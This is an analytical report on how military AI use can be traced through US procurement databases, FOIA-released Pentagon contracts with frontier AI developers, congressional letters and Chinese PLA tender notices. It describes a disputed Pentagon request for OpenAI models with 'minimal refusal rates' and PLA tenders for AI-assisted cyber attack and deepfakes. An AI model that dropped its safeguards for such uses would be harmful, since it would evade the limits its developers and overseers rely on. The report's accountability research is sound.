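The two maximum values differ by a factor of 100. OpenAI described the award as a pilot programme with a $200 million ceiling, which agrees with the announcement. Officials may have entered only the work they had ordered so far in the database. Anyone totalling awards will get a very different figure for this agreement depending on which source they use. The database also lists the place of work as Las Vegas, although its description says the Washington area, so a map of AI spending based on the database would assign the award to Nevada.

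Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award with big technology contracts that spread a headline sum over many years and guarantee little of it. The completion date was only a year away, which suggested the money would be paid out quickly. Over the next nine months, officials postponed the end date by a year and raised the maximum value by one dollar.

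The announcement is deliberately vague, saying only that OpenAI will develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", which covers almost everything the Pentagon does. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the company would prototype AI agents for routine tasks that people do now. The money came from the research budget, which fits a trial better than daily use. But the records do not name a unit, a task or a model version. They also do not show whether the prototype worked or whether the award was connected to ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil in August 2026.

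The Pentagon's spending on OpenAI also goes beyond the $2 million. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave the company $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. Both entries carry the same supplier code, so a search for that code would have turned up the second award. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, Poulson found only one earlier discussion of it written by a person, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company. At that point, the award was the largest payment to OpenAI in the public federal records.

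### Classified awards and late publication

The 2006 law behind USAspending does not require agencies to disclose classified information, and the database does not indicate when a classified award is missing. In a 2024 study for Brown University, Gonzalez cites an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company between 2018 and 2022. Gonzalez argues that the true value is probably much higher, because many of the largest known contracts with technology companies are classified and absent from public databases.

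An absent record does not prove that a contract is secret. Toh and Ayoub could not find a public procurement record for Titan, Palantir's battlefield intelligence system for the Army, even though the trade press had covered the award in 2024. They found a ceiling of $463 million for one Palantir contract with Special Operations Command, but no figure for the money obligated.

Unclassified defence awards are published after a 90-day delay, according to the Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability* notice, while civilian contracts generally reach USAspending within five days. The delay applies to individual awards, not to the department's account totals. If the Pentagon had signed a replacement contract on 27 February 2026, the day the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the entry would have appeared in late May. By then the department had already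 announced its agreements with eight other companies. The delay hardly matters for historical research, but it makes the database a poor source of early warning. The Pentagon's daily announcements are faster but leave out smaller awards such as Cyber Command's.

Very small purchases may never appear in USAspending. By law, agencies must report award transactions of $25,000 or more, and procurement rules extend this to contracts above a "micro-purchase" threshold, which was $10,000 in 2022. An office that bought 40 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month each would spend $9,600 a year, below both thresholds.

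### Prototype agreements

Both OpenAI awards are prototype agreements, which US law classes as "other transactions" and exempts from most ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon favours them for AI because they suit companies that do not normally sell to the military. These agreements are not listed on USAspending, the government's main spending website. Anyone who searched only that site would miss the CDAO's awards to OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the $22 billion headset project, which began as one of these agreements.

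Officials do enter prototype agreements in FPDS, but the database has become harder to use. Poulson reports that its public website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov in late February 2026. Viewing the Cyber Command award there requires a government login account, which anyone can open, and SAM.gov also limits how fast a program can download records. The change mostly hurts researchers who download thousands of entries to look for patterns.

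To close the gap on USAspending, a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (2025), would require agencies to report other transactions there. Bartlesville Radio's *Senate Says* (2026) reported in June that the Senate had approved the bill unanimously. It is unclear whether the bill has become law. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, marks the House version as law on its *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* page but still lists the Senate version as in committee, so its labels may not be reliable.

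According to PolicyRisk, the Senate version of the bill also calls for a yearly report that totals the awards missing from USAspending and gives reasons for their absence, such as classified work. Researchers would then have an official figure for how much is missing, even if they could not see the awards themselves.

### Subcontracts and AI inside larger purchases

A frontier model often reaches the military through another company, as Claude did through Palantir and Amazon. The government then contracts with the integrator or the cloud host, and the developer appears in the records, if at all, as a subcontractor. Under the rules in *About the Data*, the main contractor must report any subcontract worth $30,000 or more by the end of the following month. Agencies do not enter these data themselves, and they vary widely in how closely they check them.

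Subcontract records can understate or overstate spending. Some contractors file late or leave fields blank. Others used to report all their past subcontracts again each month, so the total sometimes exceeded the value of the main contract. Controls introduced in March 2025 should prevent this, but older duplicates can still distort studies of earlier years. *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) ranked technology companies using both contract and subcontract records but kept the subcontracting estimates separate from direct contracts, which is sensible given these errors.

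Some entries are false. Security researcher Ronald Lovelace inserted two $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into the official data to demonstrate a weakness, and reported it to the inspector general of the agency that runs the system. Both entries were still there when Poulson wrote about them in 2026. Years earlier, Poulson had found a listing for a $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to itself, which officials later removed. Fake entries are probably rare, but a $1 billion entry would exceed everything Palantir earned from the Pentagon in fiscal 2025.

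A larger purchase can also include AI without any subcontract that reveals it. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and it had awarded $1 billion of that by the time of Toh and Ayoub's report. All four companies offer AI models through their cloud services. An order for cloud computing may pay for storage, a language model, or both, and the total does not separate them.

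AI in weapons is also hard to trace in public budgets and contract records. The Air Force expects to spend $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029 on drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft, but there is no public breakdown between airframes and software. The software company Applied Intuition entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms, and planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones. That use would not appear in a search for OpenAI's contracts.

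### Free and discounted access

Spending is a reasonable proxy for use only while prices stay roughly stable, and developers have been providing their models to the US government for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year (GSA, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI replaced that offer with one that waived the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved usage charges (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

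At the normal fee, licences for 3 million people, about the number GenAI.mil is meant to serve, would cost $540 million a year. Under the new offer, the same licences would add nothing to the spending records. It is unclear whether the Pentagon gets ChatGPT on these terms. But GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The government has fewer civilian employees than that, so the figure probably includes military personnel.

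GSA also credits the agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. Even if that estimate is too high, it suggests that low spending on chatbots in these years reflects low prices more than low use. If agencies start paying full price when the offers end, recorded spending will jump even if nobody uses AI more than before.

### Intelligence budgets

The US government publishes little about intelligence spending beyond two annual totals, one for the national intelligence programme and one for military intelligence. Together they came to more than $100 billion for fiscal 2024, but the government does not break either figure down by agency or technology. The Intelligence Community Management Account, which funds the Director of National Intelligence's staff, is on the official list of bodies that do not report to USAspending.

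Press reports describe a few large contracts. The best known is a 2020 cloud agreement with Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, which lets the agencies run AI on secret data. The share spent on AI is not public. If the agencies spent $300 million on frontier models one year and $600 million the next, the published total would rise by about 0.3%, and nobody outside government could tell that AI was the reason.

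## Contract texts released through lawsuits and congressional letters

The contract papers behind the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards reveal much more than the procurement database does. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported on over 400 pages from the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site had sued for the documents under FOIA with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted them online.

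The papers include the original agreements from the summer of 2025 and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Of the released contracts, only OpenAI's covers work on classified networks. When the article appeared, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

### What the companies agreed to do

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, advise CDAO on its AI strategy, and brief officials on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. In return, they may receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI, which they comment on.

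The suppliers therefore help shape the strategy under which the Pentagon will buy their products. Some of their staff may also know a good deal about planned military uses that do not appear in any public record.

Google's own duties included giving the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI and leading seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated situation. The Pentagon hoped this contact would help refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

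Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that company engineers were helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also said that Anthropic and OpenAI had talked of firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention autonomous systems. The passages The Intercept quotes only partly support her, because "autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, unarmed vehicles or software agents. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Anthropic maintains its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses. Too much of the contract text is blacked out for readers to settle the point.

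The companies also had to predict the dangers their own future models might pose, through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the contracts, AI developers can foresee the next wave of technology and help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that this is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessors.

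Khlaaf is right that a company has little reason to stress faults that could drive away a customer. But independent assessors cannot warn about a model they have never seen, and the developer always sees it first. The Pentagon could sensibly pay for advice from both. The contract papers show that it ordered the forecasts, but not what the companies predicted or whether officials acted on it.

The Pentagon added deliverables as the project went on. Officials redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the public can read about the seminars and briefings of 2025 but not about much of the work that followed.

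### OpenAI's classified-network contract

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed the amendment that let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Under it, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help government staff set up and use the system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world.

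The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which officials blacked out in full. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. That comparison is weak, because the Pentagon had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks. The heading could refer to OpenAI checking how the military uses its model, to the Pentagon checking OpenAI's engineers, or to something more technical.

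OpenAI published its own account of the safeguards, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, first released on 28 February, and gave three reasons why its limits were enforceable. It said that the models run only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, that OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack" (the software that checks and blocks requests), and that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay "in the loop". The blacked-out section may cover some of the same safeguards. If it does, the government withheld terms that OpenAI had already publicised, though OpenAI's account may leave out exceptions.

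The engineers clause also leaves unclear what "in the loop" means. The lines that The Intercept quotes assign the engineers to help users but give them no supervisory role.

OpenAI changed the surveillance terms within days, after a public backlash. According to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use personal data bought from brokers. The wording OpenAI published on 2 March also covers bought data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added that intelligence agencies could not use the models without a further change to the contract.

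Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, found a gap in the new wording, which bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. If an analyst asks for a summary of a large dataset and the answer happens to include details about particular Americans, the two sides could disagree about whether that counts as intentional surveillance. The released contract is dated 27 February, so it does not include the March wording, which readers can see only in the excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish.

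The release answered a question Tillipman raised in March, when OpenAI had not revealed what kind of contract it had signed. The papers show that the February deal amended the 2025 prototype agreement. A company that objects to a government action under an ordinary federal contract can use a disputes process set out in law, but under a prototype agreement it has only the rights it negotiated. Even the ordinary process usually ends in a payment months or years later, so it would not stop a disputed use while it was happening.

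### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Commercial AI models decline some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. One of the released documents suggested that the Pentagon had ordered a version of OpenAI's technology that would rarely refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes what happened next.

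The document is labelled "P00003", the number of an update to OpenAI's agreement. Its list of what OpenAI must deliver includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026, which records that OpenAI agreed that day to an update with the same number.

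The Intercept had good reason to treat the text as final because it had requested only executed contracts, had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and had received no papers marked as drafts. When it checked, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.

The Intercept also contacted OpenAI. Hours after giving the confirmation, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, then said the document might be a draft but that he was not sure what it was. He promised a full account of how officials came to release it, but later stopped replying.

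Days later, the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would supply the correct one, but did not say when. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it, and the department agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed" to such a term. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company.

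| Document | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text labelled P00003 | Someone drafted a clause on "minimal refusal rates" | Proof that this is the text the parties signed |
| Paper signed on 6 February | OpenAI agreed to an update numbered P00003 | The wording it agreed to |
| Amendment of 27 February | It has the same heading on "Mission Models" | Everything under the heading, which officials blacked out |
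| "Correct" P00003 | The government lawyer promised it | The document itself |

OpenAI and The Intercept agree that the Pentagon wanted the clause, since OpenAI's defence is that the department proposed it. The request fits Hegseth's January AI strategy memorandum, in which he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Udinmwen (2026) kept to this safer claim in the headline, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. The government released the papers officially, which is why they seemed so reliable, but the article's summary wrongly calls them "leaked".

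They still disagree about whether OpenAI ever signed the clause. The Pentagon's denial does not settle this, because "active" might exclude a version that a later amendment had replaced. OpenAI's denial is not ambiguous in this way, and lying would be risky because the signed text could still come out in the same lawsuit. OpenAI is probably telling the truth, and the Pentagon probably released the wrong file. The lawyer's first confirmation is weak evidence against this, because the lawyer presumably relied on what the department had supplied.

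But this is a judgement about people's incentives, and anyone with the signed contract could check whether it is right. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has handed over the correct version since September. If it hands over that version with the passage on Mission Models blacked out, as in the February amendment, the dispute will remain unresolved.

It is also unclear what the clause would have meant. Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is also possible, since a model trained for the public may refuse a routine question about how a missile works, and an army would reasonably want one that answers it. The released text does not include a target refusal rate or examples of requests the model should stop refusing.

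### Other requests for records

The 400 pages are a good result for such a request. Biddle, the reporter who obtained them, had asked the Pentagon in March 2018 for records about Project Maven's use of Google technology. Almost a year later, the department replied that it had found about 5,000 pages and would release none. Some contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information, but the department claimed it could withhold every page under a law on "critical infrastructure security information" (The Intercept, 2019).

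Biddle sued. In court the Pentagon defended only the infrastructure argument and reserved the right to raise others later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In September 2024, more than six years after the original request, the judge found that the department had not adequately explained how the records related to critical infrastructure, as Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) reported. The judge did not order the Pentagon to release anything, but denied both sides' requests for a decision and left them free to try again.

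The American Civil Liberties Union filed a similar suit in April 2024. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) sought records on how the National Security Agency uses AI and how this affects Americans' rights. By June 2025, the parties in two AI records cases, one about the Pentagon and one about the NSA, were still negotiating or had only begun to exchange documents, according to Mealey's *Parties* (2025). These are probably Biddle's case and the ACLU's.

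Officials can be just as guarded about small, unclassified purchases. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid the AI platform Ask Sage $109,490 for unclassified work, which the December 2023 procurement record describes only as a "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". When reporters asked for the contract documents, the laboratory sent page after page of solid black, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. An adversary would have learned very little from the name of an office that was trying out a chatbot, so the redactions suggest habit more than danger.

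Some requests stall. The journalist Joseph Cox asked for the invoices, purchase orders and contracts behind one defence award to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI models. The Navy referred him to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. His request, posted as *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, was still awaiting a response in March 2025.

The Pentagon has also deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Project Maven contract with the staffing company ECS Federal. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that an official took ten days to cite a legal basis, the national security exceptions in federal procurement rules. A researcher who had not saved a copy would have had no sign that the contracts existed, and so no reason to request them.

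Lawsuits between the Pentagon and a supplier reveal a different kind of information, because each side wants to prove its case. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) reported that Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. Passages of its complaint quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* describe an ultimatum that expired at 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms, the department would either cut it out of the defence supply chain or force it to allow unlimited use of Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

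These are one party's allegations, but the second threat suggests that the Pentagon was doing more than experimenting with Claude. It would hardly have considered compelling the company to keep supplying a model it was only testing. Records requests have produced nothing comparable to the California court's description of how Claude runs inside the Pentagon. However, outsiders get this kind of evidence only when a supplier sues the government, and the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms have not sued.

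### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress can ask for documents without going through FOIA, and some hold security clearances. On 25 March 2026, six Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, wrote to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI and other companies that had reportedly agreed to supply AI for military use. In the letters, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the senators asked nine questions and gave the companies until 3 April to answer.

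The senators first asked which models each company had supplied, on which computer systems and at which classification levels, which the spending records do not show. They offered to receive the answer by classified courier. They also asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for lethal autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance, and whether the contracts required a human to monitor autonomous strikes.

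Two of the senators' questions relate directly to the engineers clause that became public six months later. An engineer with a clearance who sees the military misuse a model may be unable to tell a manager who lacks a clearance. The senators asked whether the companies had a procedure for this. They also asked when a company would report unlawful use to Congress, and whether its contract limited its freedom to do so.

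Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth ten questions on 6 July and requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible (Warren, 2026). She first asked for the full terms agreed with each of the eight companies that the Pentagon had announced in May, including changes proposed during the negotiations. An answer would have covered the subject of the P00003 dispute two months before the dispute became public.

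Warren also asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies, whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Beyond the contracts, she asked whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of choosing targets and how it checks the results, whether it runs AI on bulk data about Americans, and how it compares models from different suppliers before picking one for a job.

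Warren had written to the department in March as well. In July she complained that, despite such requests, the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. It is unclear whether Hegseth answered the July letter, or whether the companies answered Warner and the other senators. Some replies may be classified. No one is legally required to answer a letter from individual senators, and none of these senators belonged to the majority party, which could have issued a subpoena.

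### What a contract can prove

A signed contract is strong evidence of what each side may do, what it must do and what work the parties intended. It is also better evidence than a company's summary, if the released text is the one the parties signed. The released papers show that the Pentagon wanted more from AI developers than access to a chatbot, and that from February 2026 OpenAI could send engineers to combatant commands. No spending record or press release had established either point.

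A contract's text is much weaker evidence of what happened after it was signed. It does not show whether any engineers who "can be deployed" were sent, or whether scheduled tabletop exercises took place. Deliverables get postponed or dropped, and a general phrase such as "intelligence analysis" could cover one trial or the daily work of a thousand analysts. Invoices, delivery receipts and test reports would be better evidence of use, which is presumably why Cox asked for invoices.

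A contract that bans a use does not prove that the government refrains from it. Tillipman argues that under an "any lawful use" standard, the government usually decides first what is lawful, and often nobody else is in a position to decide at the time. A released contract may also not contain the terms that apply. When a model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir, a private agreement between the integrator and the developer may set those terms, and FOIA covers only records that agencies hold.

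The Pentagon has published a few totals for actual use. According to its announcement of the May agreements, which Warren quotes, more than 1.3 million staff were using its AI and had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 90 million prompts would average only about 14 per person per month. That average could reflect a small group of heavy users and a very large number of people who tried the tool once or twice, and none of the 400 pages would help identify which units are in which group.

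## Chinese military procurement notices

When a PLA unit wants to buy AI, it often posts a notice online that describes the system, sometimes specifying the processor and the language model, and invites companies to bid. By contrast, reporters had to sue the Pentagon to learn what it had asked AI companies to deliver. Reuters noted in an October 2025 investigation, carried by the Taipei Times, that the extent of China's deployment of such systems is a state secret. The notices have therefore become the main public source of information on Chinese military AI.

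### From a military website to a dataset

The PLA's weapons department opened a procurement website on 4 January 2015. According to International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*, one aim was to help private companies enter the defence market. The PLA still needs those companies because China's large state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop AI. Public notices let software firms that have never worked for the army find projects to bid on.

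A military unit may first announce that it plans to buy something, then publish a call for price quotes or an open tender with its technical requirements, and finally post an award notice that names the winner and usually the price. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET call every notice before the award a request for proposal (RFP).

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, put the number of notices on one PLA platform at around 25,000 a day. That is too many to read, so CSET's researchers filtered the documents by computer. They searched for AI-related keywords and used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each document concerned AI. For the RFPs, they also used the model to translate the text into English and extract the details of each project. People checked part of the model's work and consulted the Chinese original for the notices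 they analysed closely.

Except for medical systems, CSET counts a document if the purchase "may involve" AI systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and labelling of data. Its datasets therefore include virtual reality equipment and factory robots as well as language models, and neither dataset's total measures the PLA's interest in frontier models.

### CSET's award notices and RFPs

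*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won at least one. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The Pentagon committed nearly eight times that average to OpenAI under a single prototype agreement in 2025.

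State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA took 11 of the top 15 places. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

McFaul and colleagues conclude that newer, civilian firms appear to play a substantial part in supplying the PLA with AI. That may well be true, but public notices probably make their part look larger than it is, because the PLA publishes notices partly to reach such firms and can give secret work to its established suppliers without any notice. The study acknowledges that some of these newer firms almost certainly have state ties that they do not report.

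The study also concludes, on thin evidence, that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases over the two years. Some data for January to April 2023 are missing, so the two years can be compared only from May to December. In those months, award notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues give the increase in notices as 16%, but their figures imply 20%. Two years of data also cannot show whether the PLA bought more AI or just published more of its purchases.

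For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals (RFPs) from the same two years. They read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted algorithms that could pick out submarines in sonar data. Another RFP was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library for making fakes.

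Some buyers already wanted to use language models. One wanted a model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet, apparently to help the PLA influence particular people. Another wanted one to look for early signs of an epidemic.

Most of the RFPs had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is running many cheap experiments and does not expect all of them to succeed. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

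Probasco and colleagues chose not to count the RFPs by technique or military task, because some are too vague and others cover several tasks. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 9,000 involve a language model. Translation adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese word for "target" can mean something to attack or just an object for a camera to detect, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics without AI. Their analysis includes such cases, which is reasonable in a survey of the PLA's interests but would be a problem in a measure of its capabilities.

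Both datasets end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. Later notices are more useful for tracking frontier models.

### Requests for DeepSeek and its rivals

Over about six months of 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware maker that may work on classified projects and relies mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips.

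Cheung and Lau, who published their study with the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, also read papers by Chinese military researchers. Some of these papers were less positive than the tenders. Experts at an army artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They thought V3 was better suited to such platforms, but that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is odd because the full versions of R1 and V3 are equally large. Other analysts worried about leaks and about attackers manipulating the model.

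The study's summary states that procurement documents "show" the PLA "is adopting" systems like DeepSeek, while its conclusion calls adoption "nascent". The evidence better supports the conclusion. A tender shows only that a unit wanted a tool, and the researchers' doubts suggest that some of the PLA's experts were not yet ready to rely on one.

Reuters received the Jamestown study early and tried to check it. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. They could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, or confirm Cheung's claim that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that say they use only Chinese hardware.

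In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. Reuters also could not verify a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours.

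CSET has continued to collect notices. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick described several requests for language models in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and promised a full study. That study may still be unpublished, since it is not among the September 2026 titles on CSET's *Reports* page. More recent notices appear in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises that report.

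| Date of notice | Models | What the buyer wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training network for cyber operations | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for infrared and electromagnetic modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
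| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and AI agents, developed on a network with no internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

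Reuters had seen only one tender for Qwen in 2025, but Qwen appears repeatedly in the 2026 notices. This suggests that some buyers care little which Chinese model they get, though it does not prove a trend, because the committees chose their examples.

All of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A PLA unit therefore needs no contract with DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the developer may never learn that the unit is using its model. A unit that already has servers and capable engineers could install a model without buying anything, so it would have no reason to publish a notice, and its use of the model would not appear in procurement records.

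### What individual notices contain

A military unit in Anhui Province published the cyber training notice in March 2025. The unit wanted a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", which McFaul and Bresnick identify as a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attacking and defending computers. The system had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

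The unit apparently wanted a language model to help plan or carry out practice break-ins. The notice is good evidence of interest in using frontier models for hacking, but it does not show that the PLA has attacked anyone with DeepSeek. The House committees did not identify a live operation either.

They cite a cyber range notice dated 10 July that contains the same two phrases about attack and penetration. It could be a second attempt to buy the Anhui system, a different unit could have copied the wording, or one of the dates could be wrong. Anyone counting both notices might count one project twice.

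The full text of more ordinary notices is available from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha. NUDT's *需求参数公示* (2025), a statement of required specifications, describes a room where AI would analyse how students move during physical training. Cameras and sensors would record them running, crossing obstacles and jumping. Deep learning models would then generate personal training plans and flag movements likely to cause injury. The equipment list includes servers with graphics chips, face recognition cameras, a treadmill, a low wall and a vaulting box.

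This notice would probably count as AI-related under CSET's definition, although it has very little to do with combat. It also gives more information about expected use than many requests for battlefield AI. The supplier must provide two years of on-site support, including maintenance and training, so the university evidently planned to use the room regularly.

Other NUDT notices leave out essential details. In NUDT's *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025), a notice for teaching and data analysis software, the university said it would give the winning supplier its detailed coding standards only after the supplier signed a confidentiality agreement. It also reserved the right to add requirements to part of the work during the project. The finished software may therefore differ from the published specification.

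NUDT's *比价文件* (2026), issued in April, invited suppliers to compete on price for a single portable server. The server had to have a Chinese Phytium processor, the Chinese Kylin operating system, at least 128 gigabytes of memory and a wheeled case, with delivery in Changsha within 30 days of the award. The notice does not include the server's purpose. The specifications list no AI chip, so the server could hardly run a large language model at a useful speed, but a keyword search for "server" would not reveal that.

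In a July 2026 document with the same title, *比价文件* (2026), NUDT sought a security test of "a certain imaging detection system". The tester would have 30 days to review the code, scan for weaknesses, simulate attacks and test again after repairs. It would also help prepare a report for the design review at which officials decide whether to approve the equipment. The notice does not mention AI, but it shows how a routine purchase can be better evidence of progress than an ambitious request, because a simulated attack requires a system that already exists. Repairs, training courses and repeat orders would also be useful signs that a unit was using an AI system.

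### From a request to a working system

CSET has more than 9,000 RFPs and 2,857 award notices from the same two years. Dividing one total by the other would not give the share of requests that led to a contract, because a single purchase can produce both a notice of intent and a tender, some award notices from early 2023 are missing, and the PLA may not publish every award. A researcher would have to link each request to its own award notice to calculate a success rate.

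The PLA has not received every chip it requested. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the records cover 2019 to 2025 and include 540 requests by PLA units and academies for specific chips, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. WireScreen, the data company that published Costello's study, reports that some tenders failed and that suppliers faced shortages.

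An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters that Chinese-made chips could already meet all of the country's military needs. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in November 2026 that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's chips and that Chinese processors lagged behind American ones, as reported in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The hundreds of requests in the notices are strong evidence that PLA units want American chips, but they don't show how much the PLA depends on them. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot assess the scale of its use.

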